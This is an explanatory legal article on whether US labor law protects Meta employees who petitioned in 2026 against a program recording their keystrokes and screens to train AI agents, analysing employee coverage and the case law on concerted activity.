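# Does US labor law protect Meta employees who petitioned against AI-training monitoring in 2026?

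## Meta's tracking program, the petition and the law it cited

In the spring of 2026, employees of Meta Platforms, which owns Facebook and Instagram, protested against software that the company was installing on their work computers to record how they typed, clicked and moved the mouse. Meta wanted the recordings as training data for AI agents, programs that carry out computer tasks on their own. On 12 May, employees left flyers around several US offices asking colleagues to sign a petition against the recording. The flyers and the petition both cited the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 ("the Act"), the federal law on group action by most private-sector employees, as protecting their readers.

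The petition's sentence about labor law is broadly right about protest for most of Meta's US staff, with exceptions for some jobs and some ways of protesting. It does not address whether the Act limits the recording itself. Meta suspended the program in June 2026 after a security failure but has not cancelled it. The suspension does not make the legal claim moot, because the Act protects the people who protested, and an employer can retaliate against a signer long after the software stops running.

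### What the software recorded

Meta calls the program the Model Capability Initiative (MCI). A staff AI research scientist announced it in a memo on 21 April 2026, in an internal channel of Meta Superintelligence Labs, the unit that builds the company's AI models. Allwork.Space's *Meta To Track Employee Keystrokes, Mouse Movements To Train AI Models* (2026), a republished Reuters report, describes the memo. The tool would run on US employees' computers, within a list of work-related apps and websites, and capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots for context. The stated reason was that Meta's models still struggled with things people do without thinking, such as picking from a dropdown menu or using a keyboard shortcut, and employees could supply the missing examples "simply by doing their daily work".

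Paul and Sterling, two Reuters reporters who saw internal documents, wrote on 29 May that MCI was drawing data from more than 200 apps and websites, and Meta confirmed that the figure was roughly right. In a question-and-answer document for staff, Meta also acknowledged that the tool would capture the contents of emails and direct messages sent to US employees, wherever the sender was. Dave Arnold, a Meta spokesperson, said that the program focused on how people interact with computers, not on the content of their screens. Both statements can be true, because a tool that photographs a screen to record where the menus are will also capture any open message. Employees plan much of a protest in messages, so capturing those messages matters for labor law as well as privacy.

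One employee thought the program collected much more. She analyzed MCI's log files with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and concluded that Meta had attached the tool to its existing data-security software. By her account, this gave MCI access to code changes, web addresses visited, text copied to the clipboard and the times a computer slept and woke, all of which it stored unencrypted. She wrote that so much data would allow "a complete behavioral model of how a knowledge worker does their job". Colleagues replicated the analysis. Arnold called its conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but declined to answer questions about specific claims. The post later disappeared, and Arnold would not say whether Meta had removed it. Meta has acknowledged the number of apps and the capture of messages, but the employee's broader claims remain in dispute.

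Accounts of the program also mention AI for Work and the Agent Transformation Accelerator, which are the old and new names of a wider Meta plan. MCI is a recording tool that collects data for that plan, and the petition's demand concerns the recording. On 20 April, the day before the MCI memo, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that the company would step up internal data collection for the plan. He described its goal as a company in which agents "primarily do the work" while people direct and review them, with the agents learning from each point at which a person had to step in. Andy Stone, another Meta spokesperson, confirmed that MCI data would be among the inputs.

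Stone also gave the company's main assurance, that Meta would use MCI data only to train models and not to assess performance. He said safeguards would protect "sensitive content" but did not explain what counted as sensitive. The staff document added that Meta would "dissociate" the data from information identifying the employee, and so could not look up or delete one person's records. If the separation works as described, a manager would find it hard to use the recordings against an individual, but the individual would have no way to check what the company holds. Some employees do not accept that Meta keeps its monitoring separate from personnel decisions. Mion (2026), in *Meta employees sue on allegations company used AI to target workers*, reported a July lawsuit in which 26 of them allege that the company used keystroke monitoring, among other tools, to select people for layoffs.

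At first, employees could not opt out of the tracking. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, a column based on interviews and screenshots of internal discussions, quotes Bosworth's answer to an employee who asked about opting out: "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop". When others worried about their health or financial information, he replied that Gmail was an approved context for the tool and that they might do best not to check personal email at work. The employees who wrote the petition alleged that executives could opt out while other employees could not.

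They also disagreed with Bosworth about the program's privacy review. He told staff that the project had completed a review of "the usual kind". According to the petition, employees had asked which reviews had taken place, and leadership had not produced a completed one. Both accounts could be true if Meta carried out a review but declined to show it.

### From the announcement to the suspension

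Within days of telling employees in the MCI memo that it would record their work to train agents, Meta confirmed that it would lay off 10% of its workforce, about 8,000 people, and leave 6,000 open positions unfilled. The Jerusalem Post, in a longer version of the Reuters report on the flyers, describes months of anger on internal platforms over the planned layoffs and over software that many employees saw as making them help design their own replacements.

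The flyers appeared on Tuesday 12 May, about a week before the layoffs were due to start. Employees put them in meeting rooms, on vending machines and on top of toilet paper dispensers. "Don't want to work at the Employee Data Extraction Factory?" they asked, and they pointed readers to the online petition. Bansal (2026), in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push*, counted at least five US offices. When Reuters asked Meta for comment, Stone referred the agency to the company's earlier statement that its models needed real examples of people using computers. That statement has nothing in it about labor law. (In Britain, where the Act does not apply, a group of Meta employees had meanwhile begun a union drive.)

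*Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative*, the letter employees were signing, is addressed to chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and "Meta Leadership". It demands that Meta not train AI models on employees' "computer-use" data, which it defines as keystrokes, mouse movements, screen content, navigation habits and similar data. The demand covers full-time employees, contingent workers and interns.

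Most of the letter's argument is about privacy, consent and trust. The employees wrote that this kind of recording would inevitably capture Social Security numbers and health information, and they doubted that Meta would keep such material safe. They cited the €91 million fine that Ireland's data protection regulator imposed on Meta in 2024 for storing user passwords in plain text, and a March 2026 incident in which an employee followed an AI agent's faulty instructions and exposed sensitive user data. They cited California's consumer privacy statutes as legal support. These statutes give employees the right to know what an employer collects about them, to have it deleted or corrected, and to limit its use.

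People signed with their names and job titles. The early signatures are mainly from software engineers, but a product designer, a research scientist, a marketing manager and an associate general counsel also signed. The names give the petition weight, but they also let Meta identify who opposes the monitoring, so signers have good reason to want to know how far the law protects them.

Meta began the layoffs on 20 May, as Reuters had reported it would, and Bansal confirms that the company let go around 10% of its staff that month. Reports in the spring had said that further large cuts would follow later in the year. Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*, reported at the end of August that Meta had explored cutting some teams by as much as 60%, but cancelled this second wave when its AI agents fell short of expectations.

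In early June, Stephane Kasriel, a vice president in Meta Superintelligence Labs, told employees in a memo that they could pause MCI's tracking for up to 30 minutes at a time or apply for a full exemption. Tolomia (2026), in *Meta is scaling back its employee keystroke-tracking program after worker backlash*, reported that the company would let some employees opt out altogether. By then the petition had more than 1,500 signatures, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked, for 30 minutes*, which presents the change as a response to it. Bansal writes more cautiously that the pushback "seemed to have had some impact". That caution is sensible, because employees had also complained that MCI sent so much data that some of them used up a month's home internet allowance within days. The petitioners replied that Meta should scrap the program "entirely, immediately,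 forever".

The program stopped later that month for another reason. *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed* (Ticong, 2026), which draws on reports by Reuters and WIRED, reports that a Meta engineer revealed that anyone inside the company could open databases of MCI data. Kasriel said that the company discovered the problem on 18 June and dealt with it within four hours, but the first fix did not hold and Meta had to restrict access further. An internal document listed the affected records, among them "private conversations" and "people & performance data". The second item seems to conflict with the assurance about performance assessments, but it shows only that the records contained such data, not that a manager used it to judge anyone. A company spokesperson said there was "no indication at this time" that employees had improperly looked at the data.

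Meta announced the pause on Monday 22 June, according to The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026). Kasriel said the company would switch MCI back on only once it was confident in its data protection controls. Meta itself chose to pause the program while it investigated the exposure, so the pause did not settle whether the program had been lawful or whether the protesters had been correct about their rights.

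Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), dated 15 September, is the last clear account of MCI's status. It described the program as suspended but not permanently cancelled, and said participation would be optional if Meta brought it back. By then, the petition had passed 1,800 signatures, and Meta had not explained how it used the data it had already gathered or whether it had trained any model on it. There were no reports of a restart or cancellation by early December 2026, so the suspension probably continues, but Meta has not publicly confirmed this.

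### The Act and the agency that enforces it

Congress passed the Act chiefly so that workers could form unions and bargain through them. Section 7, its central provision, gives employees the right to organize, to join unions and to bargain collectively. It also gives them the right to engage in "other concerted activities" for the purpose of bargaining or of "other mutual aid or protection". Activity is concerted when employees act with or on behalf of other employees, or mean their action to lead to group action. It is for mutual aid or protection when its purpose is to improve employees' lot as employees.

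Section 7 protects workers even if they have no union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum Co.* (1962), the Supreme Court applied it to seven non-union workers who had walked out of a bitterly cold machine shop. The same reasoning extends to quieter kinds of protest. *Your Rights as a Petition Creator*, a guide from Coworker.org, which hosts workplace petitions, says that its readers very likely have a legal right to ask for improvements if they ask with or on behalf of their coworkers as well as for themselves.

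Section 8(a)(1) forbids employers to interfere with, restrain or coerce employees who use their Section 7 rights. Dismissing someone for signing a protected petition is the clearest example, but an employer can break the rule without punishing anyone. The NLRB's *Your Rights during Union Organizing* states that managers may not spy on employees' union activity, make it appear that they are spying, or coercively question employees about that activity.

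The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which administers the Act, has two parts with different powers. The Board itself has up to five members, appointed by the president with the Senate's consent, who decide cases and set precedent. The General Counsel, also a presidential appointee, is the chief prosecutor, who decides which cases go forward and can argue for changes in the law but cannot make them. The agency can open a case only after someone files a charge, which is a complaint to one of its regional offices. If the regional staff find merit in the charge and the parties do not settle, the General Counsel's staff prosecute the case before an administrative law judge. Either side may appeal the judge's ruling to the Board. The Board relies on the federal courts of appeals to enforce its orders, and an employer that loses before the Board can ask those courts to overturn the decision.

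This division affects how much weight a statement about the Act deserves. General Counsels send the regional offices instructions called GC memos, which lawyers read closely because they show which cases the agency is likely to bring. The memos don't bind the Board or the courts, and the next General Counsel can withdraw them. The position on electronic monitoring has changed with the people in office.

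### What the petition's legal sentence claims

Paul's *Meta employees protest against mouse tracking tech at US offices* reports that the flyers and the petition cited the National Labor Relations Act and said that "workers are legally protected when they choose to organize" to make their conditions at work better. That sentence is the petition's only statement about labor law.

That is a fair short paraphrase of Section 7, and its purpose clause is close to "mutual aid or protection" in everyday language. "Organize" may understate the right, since some readers will take it to mean forming a union, and the Act also protects employees who only want to send a joint letter. A nervous signer might expect too much from "legally protected." The Act makes retaliation unlawful and provides a remedy afterwards, through a charge and a case that may take a long time, but it cannot stop a manager from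 retaliating in the first place. The Coworker.org guide warns that anyone who starts a campaign on the site risks dismissal or other reprisals.

The sentence is also not a claim that MCI is illegal. The petition separately argues that the data collection creates legal risk under California privacy law, but those state statutes have their own tests, and an employee's rights under them do not depend on joining a protest. The Act has no general rule against recording what employees do on a company computer. It covers monitoring that interferes with Section 7 rights, which is a narrower question than whether the software is intrusive. Paul and Sterling note that US workers have few protections against employer surveillance of any kind.

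The petition can be protected under Section 7 even if the monitoring is lawful. The workers in the cold machine shop did not have to show that the temperature broke any law, and Meta's employees do not have to show that MCI does. They can be wrong about California's privacy statutes and still be within their rights in petitioning. But a protected petition does not oblige Meta to give them what they ask for. An employer has a duty to bargain only with a union that represents a majority of the employees in a bargaining unit, so Meta could lawfully have left the letter unanswered, however many employees signed it.

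The petition also uses the word "workers", while the Act protects "employees", a term it defines to exclude several kinds of workers. The letter asks for a commitment that would cover contingent workers as well as Meta's own staff, and a company lawyer signed it. A promise of legal protection for all of them goes further than the Act does.

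## Which Meta workers the Act covers

Only an "employee" has Section 7 rights, and most of the petition's signers probably qualify. Section 2(3), as it appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 29—Labor*, covers "any employee" except farm laborers, domestic servants in private homes, people who work for a parent or spouse, independent contractors, supervisors, and anyone whose employer falls outside the Act, such as a government body or an airline. At Meta, the exclusions that matter are those for supervisors and independent contractors, plus one for managerial employees that the Supreme Court added later.

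### Pay, profession and immigration status

The definition has no pay ceiling. An engineer who earns several hundred thousand dollars a year has the same Section 7 rights as a cafeteria worker. Being classed as "exempt" does not affect these rights, though some salaried staff may assume it does. The term comes from federal wage law and means that the employer need not pay them overtime.

Doing professional work does not exclude anyone from the Act either. Section 2(12) defines a "professional employee" as an employee whose work is mainly intellectual, requires constant discretion and judgment, and draws on advanced knowledge usually gained through long specialized study. Congress wrote that definition to give professionals an extra right to vote separately on whether to share a bargaining unit with other staff.

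The Act's list of excluded workers doesn't mention citizenship or visas either. In *Sure-Tan, Inc. v. NLRB* (1984), the Supreme Court held that even workers without legal permission to be in the country are employees under the Act, so an engineer on a valid work visa is too. Signing the petition is still riskier in practice for such an engineer, because the visa usually depends on the job and a pending labor case does not extend it.

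Dismissal does not necessarily end coverage. Under Section 2(3), the Act still covers a person whose work has stopped because of an unfair labor practice (the Act's term for a violation) and who has not found a substantially equivalent job. A petition signer whom Meta fired unlawfully would therefore remain covered until she found such a job.

### Staff who set company policy

The Act does not mention managerial employees, but the Supreme Court has excluded them, as *The Definition of “Employee” in American Labor* notes. In *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace Co.* (1974), a case about buyers in a company's purchasing department, the Court held that the Act does not cover employees who formulate management policy and put it into effect. In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), the Court voted five to four to extend the exclusion to professors at a private university, where the faculty effectively decided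 which courses to offer, how to teach and grade, and which students to admit. The Court concluded that people with that much control over an institution's central business were managers, even though they were also professionals.

Under *Yeshiva*, the Act can still cover a senior engineer whose opinion carries weight. The Court said that professionals remain covered if their decisions stay within the routine performance of their duties on projects the employer assigns them. It also cited Board decisions that treated architects and engineers as employees even when they led project teams and did much of the planning.

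Suppose a senior engineer at Meta manages no one, designs much of the system that ranks posts on Instagram, and usually wins technical arguments. The Act almost certainly covers her, because she decides how a product should work but other people decide which products Meta will build and how much to spend on them. That would change if she had real authority over company policy, for example if executives routinely adopted her decisions on what employee data Meta may use to train models.

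It is harder to tell whether the Act covers the associate general counsel who signed the petition. Lawyers are professionals, and one who mainly drafts contracts is probably an employee. A lawyer who shapes company policy may be managerial. When the Board decides who can belong to a bargaining unit, it also excludes "confidential" employees, who assist the executives responsible for labor relations. That exclusion could affect some lawyers and human resources staff.

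### Leads and managers

Congress excluded supervisors from the Act in 1947, after the Supreme Court ruled that the original Act protected them. Section 2(11) lists twelve powers that can make someone a supervisor: the authority to hire, discharge, promote, transfer, lay off, recall, suspend, discipline, reward, assign or responsibly direct other employees, or to settle their grievances. One power is enough, and so is the authority to effectively recommend such an action. The person must hold the power in the employer's interest and must use "independent judgment" in exercising it, which rules out routine or clerical decisions.

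The difficult cases involve people with a little authority. Congress meant to keep protecting what a Senate report called "straw bosses, lead men, and set-up men", and a technical lead on a software team is their nearest modern equivalent. The leading decision on where to draw the line is the NLRB's *Oakwood Healthcare, Inc* (2006), about nurses at a Michigan hospital who took charge of a ward for a shift and decided which colleague would look after which patients. The Board used the case to define three phrases in Section 2(11):

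- To "assign" is to give an employee a place of work, a time of work or significant overall duties. Telling someone which small task to do next doesn't count.
- To direct "responsibly", a person must have authority to direct the work and correct it, and must face the prospect of adverse consequences if others do it badly and she fails to act.
- "Independent judgment" means forming an opinion by comparing information, free of other people's control. A choice that detailed instructions dictate is not independent. A choice is merely routine if only one option is sensible or if the sole aim is to even out workloads.

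The independent judgment required of a supervisor can be technical. The Board once treated ordinary professional judgment about the work of less-skilled staff as non-supervisory, but the Supreme Court rejected that approach in *NLRB v. Kentucky River Community Care* (2001). The test is the degree of discretion involved. This makes *Oakwood* hard to apply at technology companies, where leads routinely exercise technical judgment.

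The Board found that the hospital's twelve permanent charge nurses were supervisors because they weighed patients' needs against the skills of the available nurses. The nurses who took turns in the role remained covered by the Act because the hospital had not shown that they filled it regularly and for a substantial part of their time. Two dissenting members warned that the new definition of "assign" could remove almost all staff nurses from the Act. The majority replied that it would judge each case on its facts. On the same day, it applied the new definitions to a manufacturer's lead workers and found that they were not supervisors.

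A technical lead who assigns tasks to five other engineers and reviews their code, but has no say over their pay or discipline, is probably covered, though his position is less secure than the senior engineer's. Under *Oakwood*, sharing out a list of bugs evenly is routine work, and telling a colleague which one to fix first is a small instruction. Weighing each engineer's strengths to decide who will run the payments system for the next six months looks much more like the permanent charge nurses' work, and it could make him a supervisor if he does it regularly. Evidence that he can order his colleagues to correct their work, and that his own rating suffers when he fails to do so, could also make him a supervisor. Meta would have to prove these facts, because the burden of proof is on the party claiming that someone is a supervisor.

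An engineering manager who rates eight engineers and recommends dismissals is probably excluded. The Congressional Research Service's *The Definition of “Supervisor” Under the National Labor Relations Act (NLRA)* describes general agreement that people with significant duties such as hiring and firing are supervisors, and disagreement over those with minor ones. The manager's recommendations count only if they are effective, which in Board practice means that her superiors usually follow them without investigating for themselves. If a director reviews every proposed dismissal from scratch, her recommendations don't meet that standard. Her ratings alone would not make her a supervisor, because evaluating people is not one of the twelve supervisory powers in the Act, but they would matter if they directly determined bonuses or promotions. The Act would cover her only if none of her powers met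 the test, which is unlikely for someone who actually runs a team.

The word "manager" in a job title does not determine whether the Act covers a worker. An employer cannot make an employee a supervisor through a title or job description, as the Board repeated in *Oakwood*. Many product managers, for example, manage a product and have nobody reporting to them.

### Contractors and agency staff

The petition's demand also covers "contingent workers". Companies use this label for both self-employed people and staffing agency employees, two groups that the Act treats very differently.

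The Act does not protect independent contractors, people who are truly self-employed. To decide whether a worker is an independent contractor, the Board weighs common-law factors, beginning with how much the company controls the work. Venable's *Wigging Out* (2023) lists others, including the skill the job requires, who provides the tools and workplace, how long the person works for the company, how the company pays, and whether the work is part of its regular business.

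The Board also considers a worker's chance to make a profit or loss as a business would, but it has changed how much weight this gets. *FedEx Home Delivery* (2014) treated this "entrepreneurial opportunity" as one factor among several. *SuperShuttle* (2019) made it the principle for weighing all the others, which made it easier to classify workers as contractors. *The Atlanta Opera* (2023) overruled *SuperShuttle* and restored the 2014 test. The NLRB's *Board Modifies Independent Contractor Standard under National Labor Relations Act* reports that the Board found the opera's makeup artists, wig artists and hairstylists to be employees. According to the text of the decision on Open Casebook, only actual opportunity now counts, so a theoretical freedom to find other clients is weak evidence that a worker is a contractor.

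That test remains the law in December 2026, but it may not last. Morgan Lewis' *NLRB Returns to Pre-2019 Independent Contractor Standard* (2023) notes that the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, has twice rejected it, and an employer that loses before the Board can appeal to that court from anywhere in the country. The Board now has a 3-1 Republican majority, according to the law firm Jackson Lewis, and in September it overturned its first precedent, on a different subject, as Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts* reported. The current General Counsel has not publicly targeted the contractor test. Her list of precedents for the Board to reconsider, in *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* (Carey, 2026), includes neither *Atlanta Opera* nor *Oakwood*, though she said the list was incomplete. A separate Labor Department rule on contractors,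 dated 19 November 2026 in Littler's *DOL Releases Final Rule Regarding Independent Contractor Status*, does not change the Board's test.

A person on a staffing agency's payroll is usually an employee under the Act, however Meta classifies her. The agency is her employer and may not punish her for joining a protected petition. Whether Meta is also her employer depends on the joint-employer rule. The Board adopted the current version in 2020 and tried to replace it in 2023, but a Texas court struck down the replacement before it took effect. The NLRB's *Withdrawal of 2023 Standard for Determining Joint Employer Status* (2026) formally restored the 2020 text on 27 February.

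Under that rule, Meta is a joint employer only if it has and uses "substantial direct and immediate control" over at least one essential part of the job: wages, benefits, hours, hiring, discharge, discipline, supervision or direction. Occasional control is not enough. A power that Meta reserves in a contract but never uses can support other evidence of joint employment, but cannot establish it alone.

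Meta is probably a joint employer of an agency contractor who tests software in its office if a Meta manager regularly tells her how to do her work, gives her individual tasks and writes her performance review. If the agency's own team leader does all this and Meta only sets project deadlines, it probably isn't. Under the rule, Meta does not control her discharge merely by refusing to let her continue working under the contract, even if the agency then has no other work for her. She would lose coverage altogether only if she were in business for herself, for instance if she set her own prices, used her own equipment and served several clients.

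Meta could violate the Act in how it treats a worker even if it isn't her employer. Under Section 2(3), "employee" is not limited to the employees of a particular employer. In decisions going back to the 1970s, the Board has held that a company can violate the Act by acting against another firm's employees, for example by having the firm remove someone because of protected activity.

In 2024 the Board found that Google jointly employed a group of contract workers in Texas, who worked on YouTube Music for the outsourcing company Cognizant and had voted to unionize. The Board reached that finding under the strict 2020 standard (Iafolla and Weykamp, *NLRB Formalizes Return of First Trump Joint Employer Rule*, 2026). But the contract expired in February 2024 and the jobs ended (Labor Relations Update, *D.C. Circuit Erases NLRB Joint-Employer Order After Google-Cognizant Contract Lapses*, 2025).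 The D.C. Circuit then declared the dispute moot and canceled both the finding and the order to bargain (Bloomberg Law, *Google Dodges Joint Employer Bargaining Order Via Court Test*, 2025). The Board's decision is therefore not binding, but agency staff at Meta can point to it as an example of the evidence that once persuaded the Board.

The rule may change, because a union's challenge to it was pending in the D.C. Circuit in February 2026. *NLRB Formalizes Joint Employer Rule*, by Eskenazi, Stern and Goyal, explains that the union wants a reserved right of control to be enough to make a company a joint employer, even if the company never uses it. That would help agency workers whose contracts give Meta wide powers.

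### When a manager signs or refuses to stop the petition

If an engineering manager qualifies as a supervisor, the Act generally allows Meta to fire her for signing the petition. The rule comes from the NLRB's decision in *Parker-Robb Chevrolet, Inc* (1982), in which a car dealership had fired several employees and a supervisor named Doss. For fifteen years, the Board had treated firing a supervisor as unlawful if it was part of a wider pattern of coercing employees. According to the appeals court's opinion on Justia, the Board acknowledged that Doss's firing fit that pattern, then overruled its earlier cases. Since then, firing a supervisor has been unlawful only if it directly interferes with employees' own Section 7 rights. *The NLRB and the Discharge of Supervisors* (Bethel, 1982) calls the reform "questionable" in its subtitle. Employees who see their manager fired over a petition may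 well hesitate to sign it, but the Board considers that effect too indirect to make the firing unlawful.

Meta may not, however, fire a manager for refusing an order to threaten signers or to punish them for a protected petition, because firing her would help it violate the employees' rights. It also may not fire her for testifying against the company in an NLRB case. But Meta may lawfully order her to keep her own name off the petition. If she threatens her team, Meta will usually be responsible, because a manager ordinarily acts as the company's agent.

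### Staff in the UK

The Act does not cover Meta employees who work in Britain. The Supreme Court has refused to treat general references to foreign trade, like the one in the Act's definition of commerce, as a sign that Congress meant a law to apply abroad. In *EEOC v. Arabian American Oil Co.* (1991), the Court cited its earlier decisions on this Act when it reached the same conclusion about a civil rights statute. An employee's usual place of work matters more than nationality, so the Act covers a British engineer based in California but not an American based permanently in London.

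The UK staff are organizing with United Tech and Allied Workers, a branch of the Communication Workers Union. TNW's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026) reports that they recruit through the website Leanin.uk. Their main protection is the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992, which forbids employers to dismiss or penalize workers for belonging to an independent union or for taking part in its activities outside working hours or, with the employer's consent, during them. British law has no general equivalent of Section 7 for colleagues who protest without a union, so joining one matters more to legal protection in London than in California.

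## Why a petition against monitoring counts as protected group action

The Act protects a covered employee's protest only if it is concerted and its purpose is mutual aid or protection. The Meta petition is clearly concerted, because more than 1,600 people had signed it by mid-June 2026. Its purpose very probably qualifies too, because its one demand concerns software that records employees while they work. But the signers gave many reasons for that demand, and some would not qualify the petition for protection on their own.

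### What makes a protest concerted

The Act does not define "concerted". Employees who act together plainly qualify, so most of the case law concerns people who spoke up alone. The Board's definition comes from the case of Kenneth Prill, whom Meyers Industries fired after he refused to drive an unsafe vehicle.

The Board's rule at the time favored Prill. In *Alleluia Cushion Co.* (1975), it had ruled that one employee's safety complaints were concerted although no colleague had supported them. Federal safety law protects a whole workforce, so the Board presumed that the others agreed unless they disowned the complaint. The Board abandoned that presumption in *Meyers Industries, Inc.* (1984) (*Meyers I*). It held that action is concerted only if employees act "with or on the authority of other employees", and not solely for themselves. Prill had acted only for himself, so he lost regardless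 of how dangerous the vehicle was.

The D.C. Circuit sent the case back to the Board, partly because of a new Supreme Court decision about another driver who had refused to drive an unsafe truck. In *NLRB v. City Disposal Systems* (1984), the driver's union contract gave him the right to refuse, and the Court treated his refusal as a continuation of the group bargaining that had produced the contract. Prill had no such contract. The NLRB's *Meyers Industries, Inc* (1986), or *Meyers II*, kept the Board's 1984 definition but explained that it covers a lone employee who is trying "to initiate or to induce or to prepare for group action" or bringing "truly group complaints" to management. Even a conversation between one speaker and one listener can qualify, since most group action starts that way.

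Every later Board has said that it follows *Meyers*. They have disagreed about how to tell whether someone who speaks up in front of colleagues is trying to start something or just grumbling. In *WorldMark by Wyndham* (2011), the Board found that an employee had acted in concert when he questioned a new dress code in front of coworkers, one of whom joined in. Eight years later, in *Alstate Maintenance*, it overruled *WorldMark*. The NLRB wrote there that such decisions had "blurred the distinction between protected group action and unprotected individual action". The *Alstate* employee had remarked to coworkers that an arriving customer had tipped badly in the past, which the Board considered a gripe. It then listed five facts that would suggest a speaker wanted group action:

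- The employer had called the meeting to announce a decision about pay, hours or another condition of employment.
- The decision affected several of the employees present.
- The speaker protested against the decision and did not merely ask how it would work.
- The speaker objected to its effect on the workforce, or part of it, and not only on herself.
- The meeting was the employees' first chance to respond, so she could not have consulted colleagues beforehand.

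The Board dropped this list in *Miller Plastic Products* (2023). Ronald Vincer made plastic parts at a Pennsylvania plant when COVID-19 arrived in March 2020. At an all-hands meeting, he objected that the company lacked proper precautions and employees should not be working. A week later he asked a manager about the rules for colleagues returning after a possible exposure, and whether the plant should be open. The company fired him the next day. The NLRB's *Board Returns to Totality of Circumstances Test for Determining Concerted Activity* reports that three members rejected *Alstate*'s "mechanical checklist" and went back to weighing all the evidence. A fourth member, Marvin Kaplan, agreed that Vincer's conduct was concerted but saw no need to overrule *Alstate*, because Vincer would have won under either test.

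That agreement suggests that the two tests are closer than the argument over them makes them seem, and the first appeals court to review the decision did not consider them irreconcilable. In *Miller Plastic Products Inc v. National Labor Relations Board* (2025), the Third Circuit read the statute for itself, as the Supreme Court has required since 2024, and upheld the finding that Vincer's complaints were concerted. In its view, *Alstate*'s five facts remain relevant, but an employee can prove group purpose in other ways. The *Alstate* Board had itself written that none of the five was essential. The court sent back to the Board the separate question of whether the company would have fired Vincer anyway for talking and using his phone at work.

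### The plan to revisit *Miller Plastic*

In an August 2026 memo, General Counsel Crystal Carey put *Miller Plastic* on her list of decisions to challenge, without giving a specific reason. She had not yet formally made that challenge, and she told regional offices to keep prosecuting cases under existing Board law. Dinsmore's *NLRB's General Counsel Highlights Current and Anticipated Precedential Challenges* says she views *Miller Plastic* as protecting conduct only "tenuously connected" to the Act. But when she makes that criticism in the memo, she names only *Lion Elastomers*, a decision about abusive conduct that is also on her list.

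The Board could now agree with her, because it has the three votes it customarily requires to overrule precedent. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Watch This Space* explains that James Macy's appointment on 17 August made reversals possible. By early December there was no report that the Board had overruled *Miller Plastic*, and on 5 December OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia* still said several precedents "may face reconsideration". Overruling *Miller Plastic* would not automatically restore *Alstate*, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out, because the Board could adopt a narrower change.

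*Alstate*'s list matters little for the petition because it is used to infer what a lone speaker intended, and people who sign a joint letter are clearly acting together. Even a signer who never spoke to the others acted with them by adding a name to their demand. The employees who wrote the letter and left flyers on vending machines were trying to induce group action, which *Meyers II* covers, so they would have acted in concert even if nobody had signed. The Third Circuit reasoned that if failed attempts were not protected, an employer could get rid of a "troublesome" employee before she had a chance to win anyone over.

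The choice of test matters more for an employee who complained alone. One Meta engineer did so in an internal note that colleagues shared widely, according to *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. Futurism quotes the engineer as calling the tracking "an invasion of my privacy". Under *Alstate*, the word "my" would weaken the engineer's case, as would writing a post at leisure instead of speaking up in a meeting that Meta had called. But the note was clearly a protest, and MCI affected many other people, so the case could go either way.

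Under *Miller Plastic*, the engineer would probably win, because the Board could also consider that a petition making the same objection was circulating at the time. A large audience alone would not be enough, since the Third Circuit warned that spectators do not turn a personal gripe into a group complaint. Evidence that they share the concern can, so colleagues who agree with such a post have a reason to reply to it.

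The employee who asked Andrew Bosworth about opting out, and learned that nobody could, has a weaker case. The *Alstate* Board gave little weight to questions about how a decision would work. The *Miller Plastic* Board replied that a question is often an indirect way to criticize a policy and draw others into opposing it, and the Third Circuit agreed that this depends on the context. A question about opting out looks like criticism on a public thread full of angry colleagues, but on a quiet thread it may only be a request for information.

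Suppose instead that an engineer privately asks her manager to exempt her laptop because she uses it to message her doctor. Neither test would protect her, since she wants something only for herself. The Third Circuit made a similar distinction about work shoes: a complaint that they pinch is probably one person's gripe, but a complaint that they fail to prevent injuries might well be protected. The engineer would have a stronger case if she said that her whole team has the same problem, or if she had already signed the petition and was repeating its objection. The Third Circuit treated Vincer's private question to the manager as an extension of what he had said at the meeting, and it cited a Ninth Circuit decision that protects a lone act if it is "a logical outgrowth" of earlier group action. The Ninth Circuit covers California, where Meta has its headquarters.

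Even before the Board changes anything, Carey's plan could affect employees who complain alone. Davis Wright Tremaine reads her memo as a signal of which theories she may decline to pursue. If an employee's claim depends on the difference between *Alstate* and *Miller Plastic*, the agency may settle it for little money or drop it.

### Seven machinists and a broken furnace

The leading case on non-union protest is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. Washington Aluminum Co.* (1962). It is relevant to both tests because the workers had complained separately for some time before acting together.

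Eight machinists worked the day shift in an uninsulated shop in Baltimore, with outside doors that people often had to open. Several of them had told the foreman it was too cold. On 5 January 1959 the outside temperature fell to 11°F, and the furnace that supplied most of the shop's heat had broken down overnight. One machinist, Caron, went to the foreman's office to warm up and found it just as cold. As they watched the others huddle together, the foreman remarked that "if those fellows had any guts at all, they would go home".

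Caron went back, repeated the remark and said he was leaving. The others talked it over. One later testified that they thought going home might get some heat into the plant. The foreman persuaded one man to stay, and the other seven walked out a few minutes after the 7:30 buzzer. The company's president arrived at about 8:20 and had ordered them fired by 9:00. The men had no union, but OnLabor notes that they contacted one after the firings and filed charges with the NLRB.

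The Board found the dismissals unlawful and ordered the company to reinstate the men with back pay. An appeals court refused to enforce the order because the men had left without first making a demand that the company could meet. The Supreme Court reversed without a dissent. Justice Hugo Black wrote that Section 7 protects group action before, during or after a demand. The men had no representative and no procedure for raising grievances, he wrote, so "they had to speak for themselves as best they could".

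The company also argued that the walkout achieved nothing because it had already been trying to repair the furnace. The Court answered that this might make the walkout unwise, but the reasonableness of workers' decisions to act together is irrelevant to whether a labor dispute exists. Meta likewise says that it has safeguards for sensitive data, and it disputes one employee's analysis of how much MCI collects. Meta could be right about both and still have no lawful ground to punish employees for petitioning.

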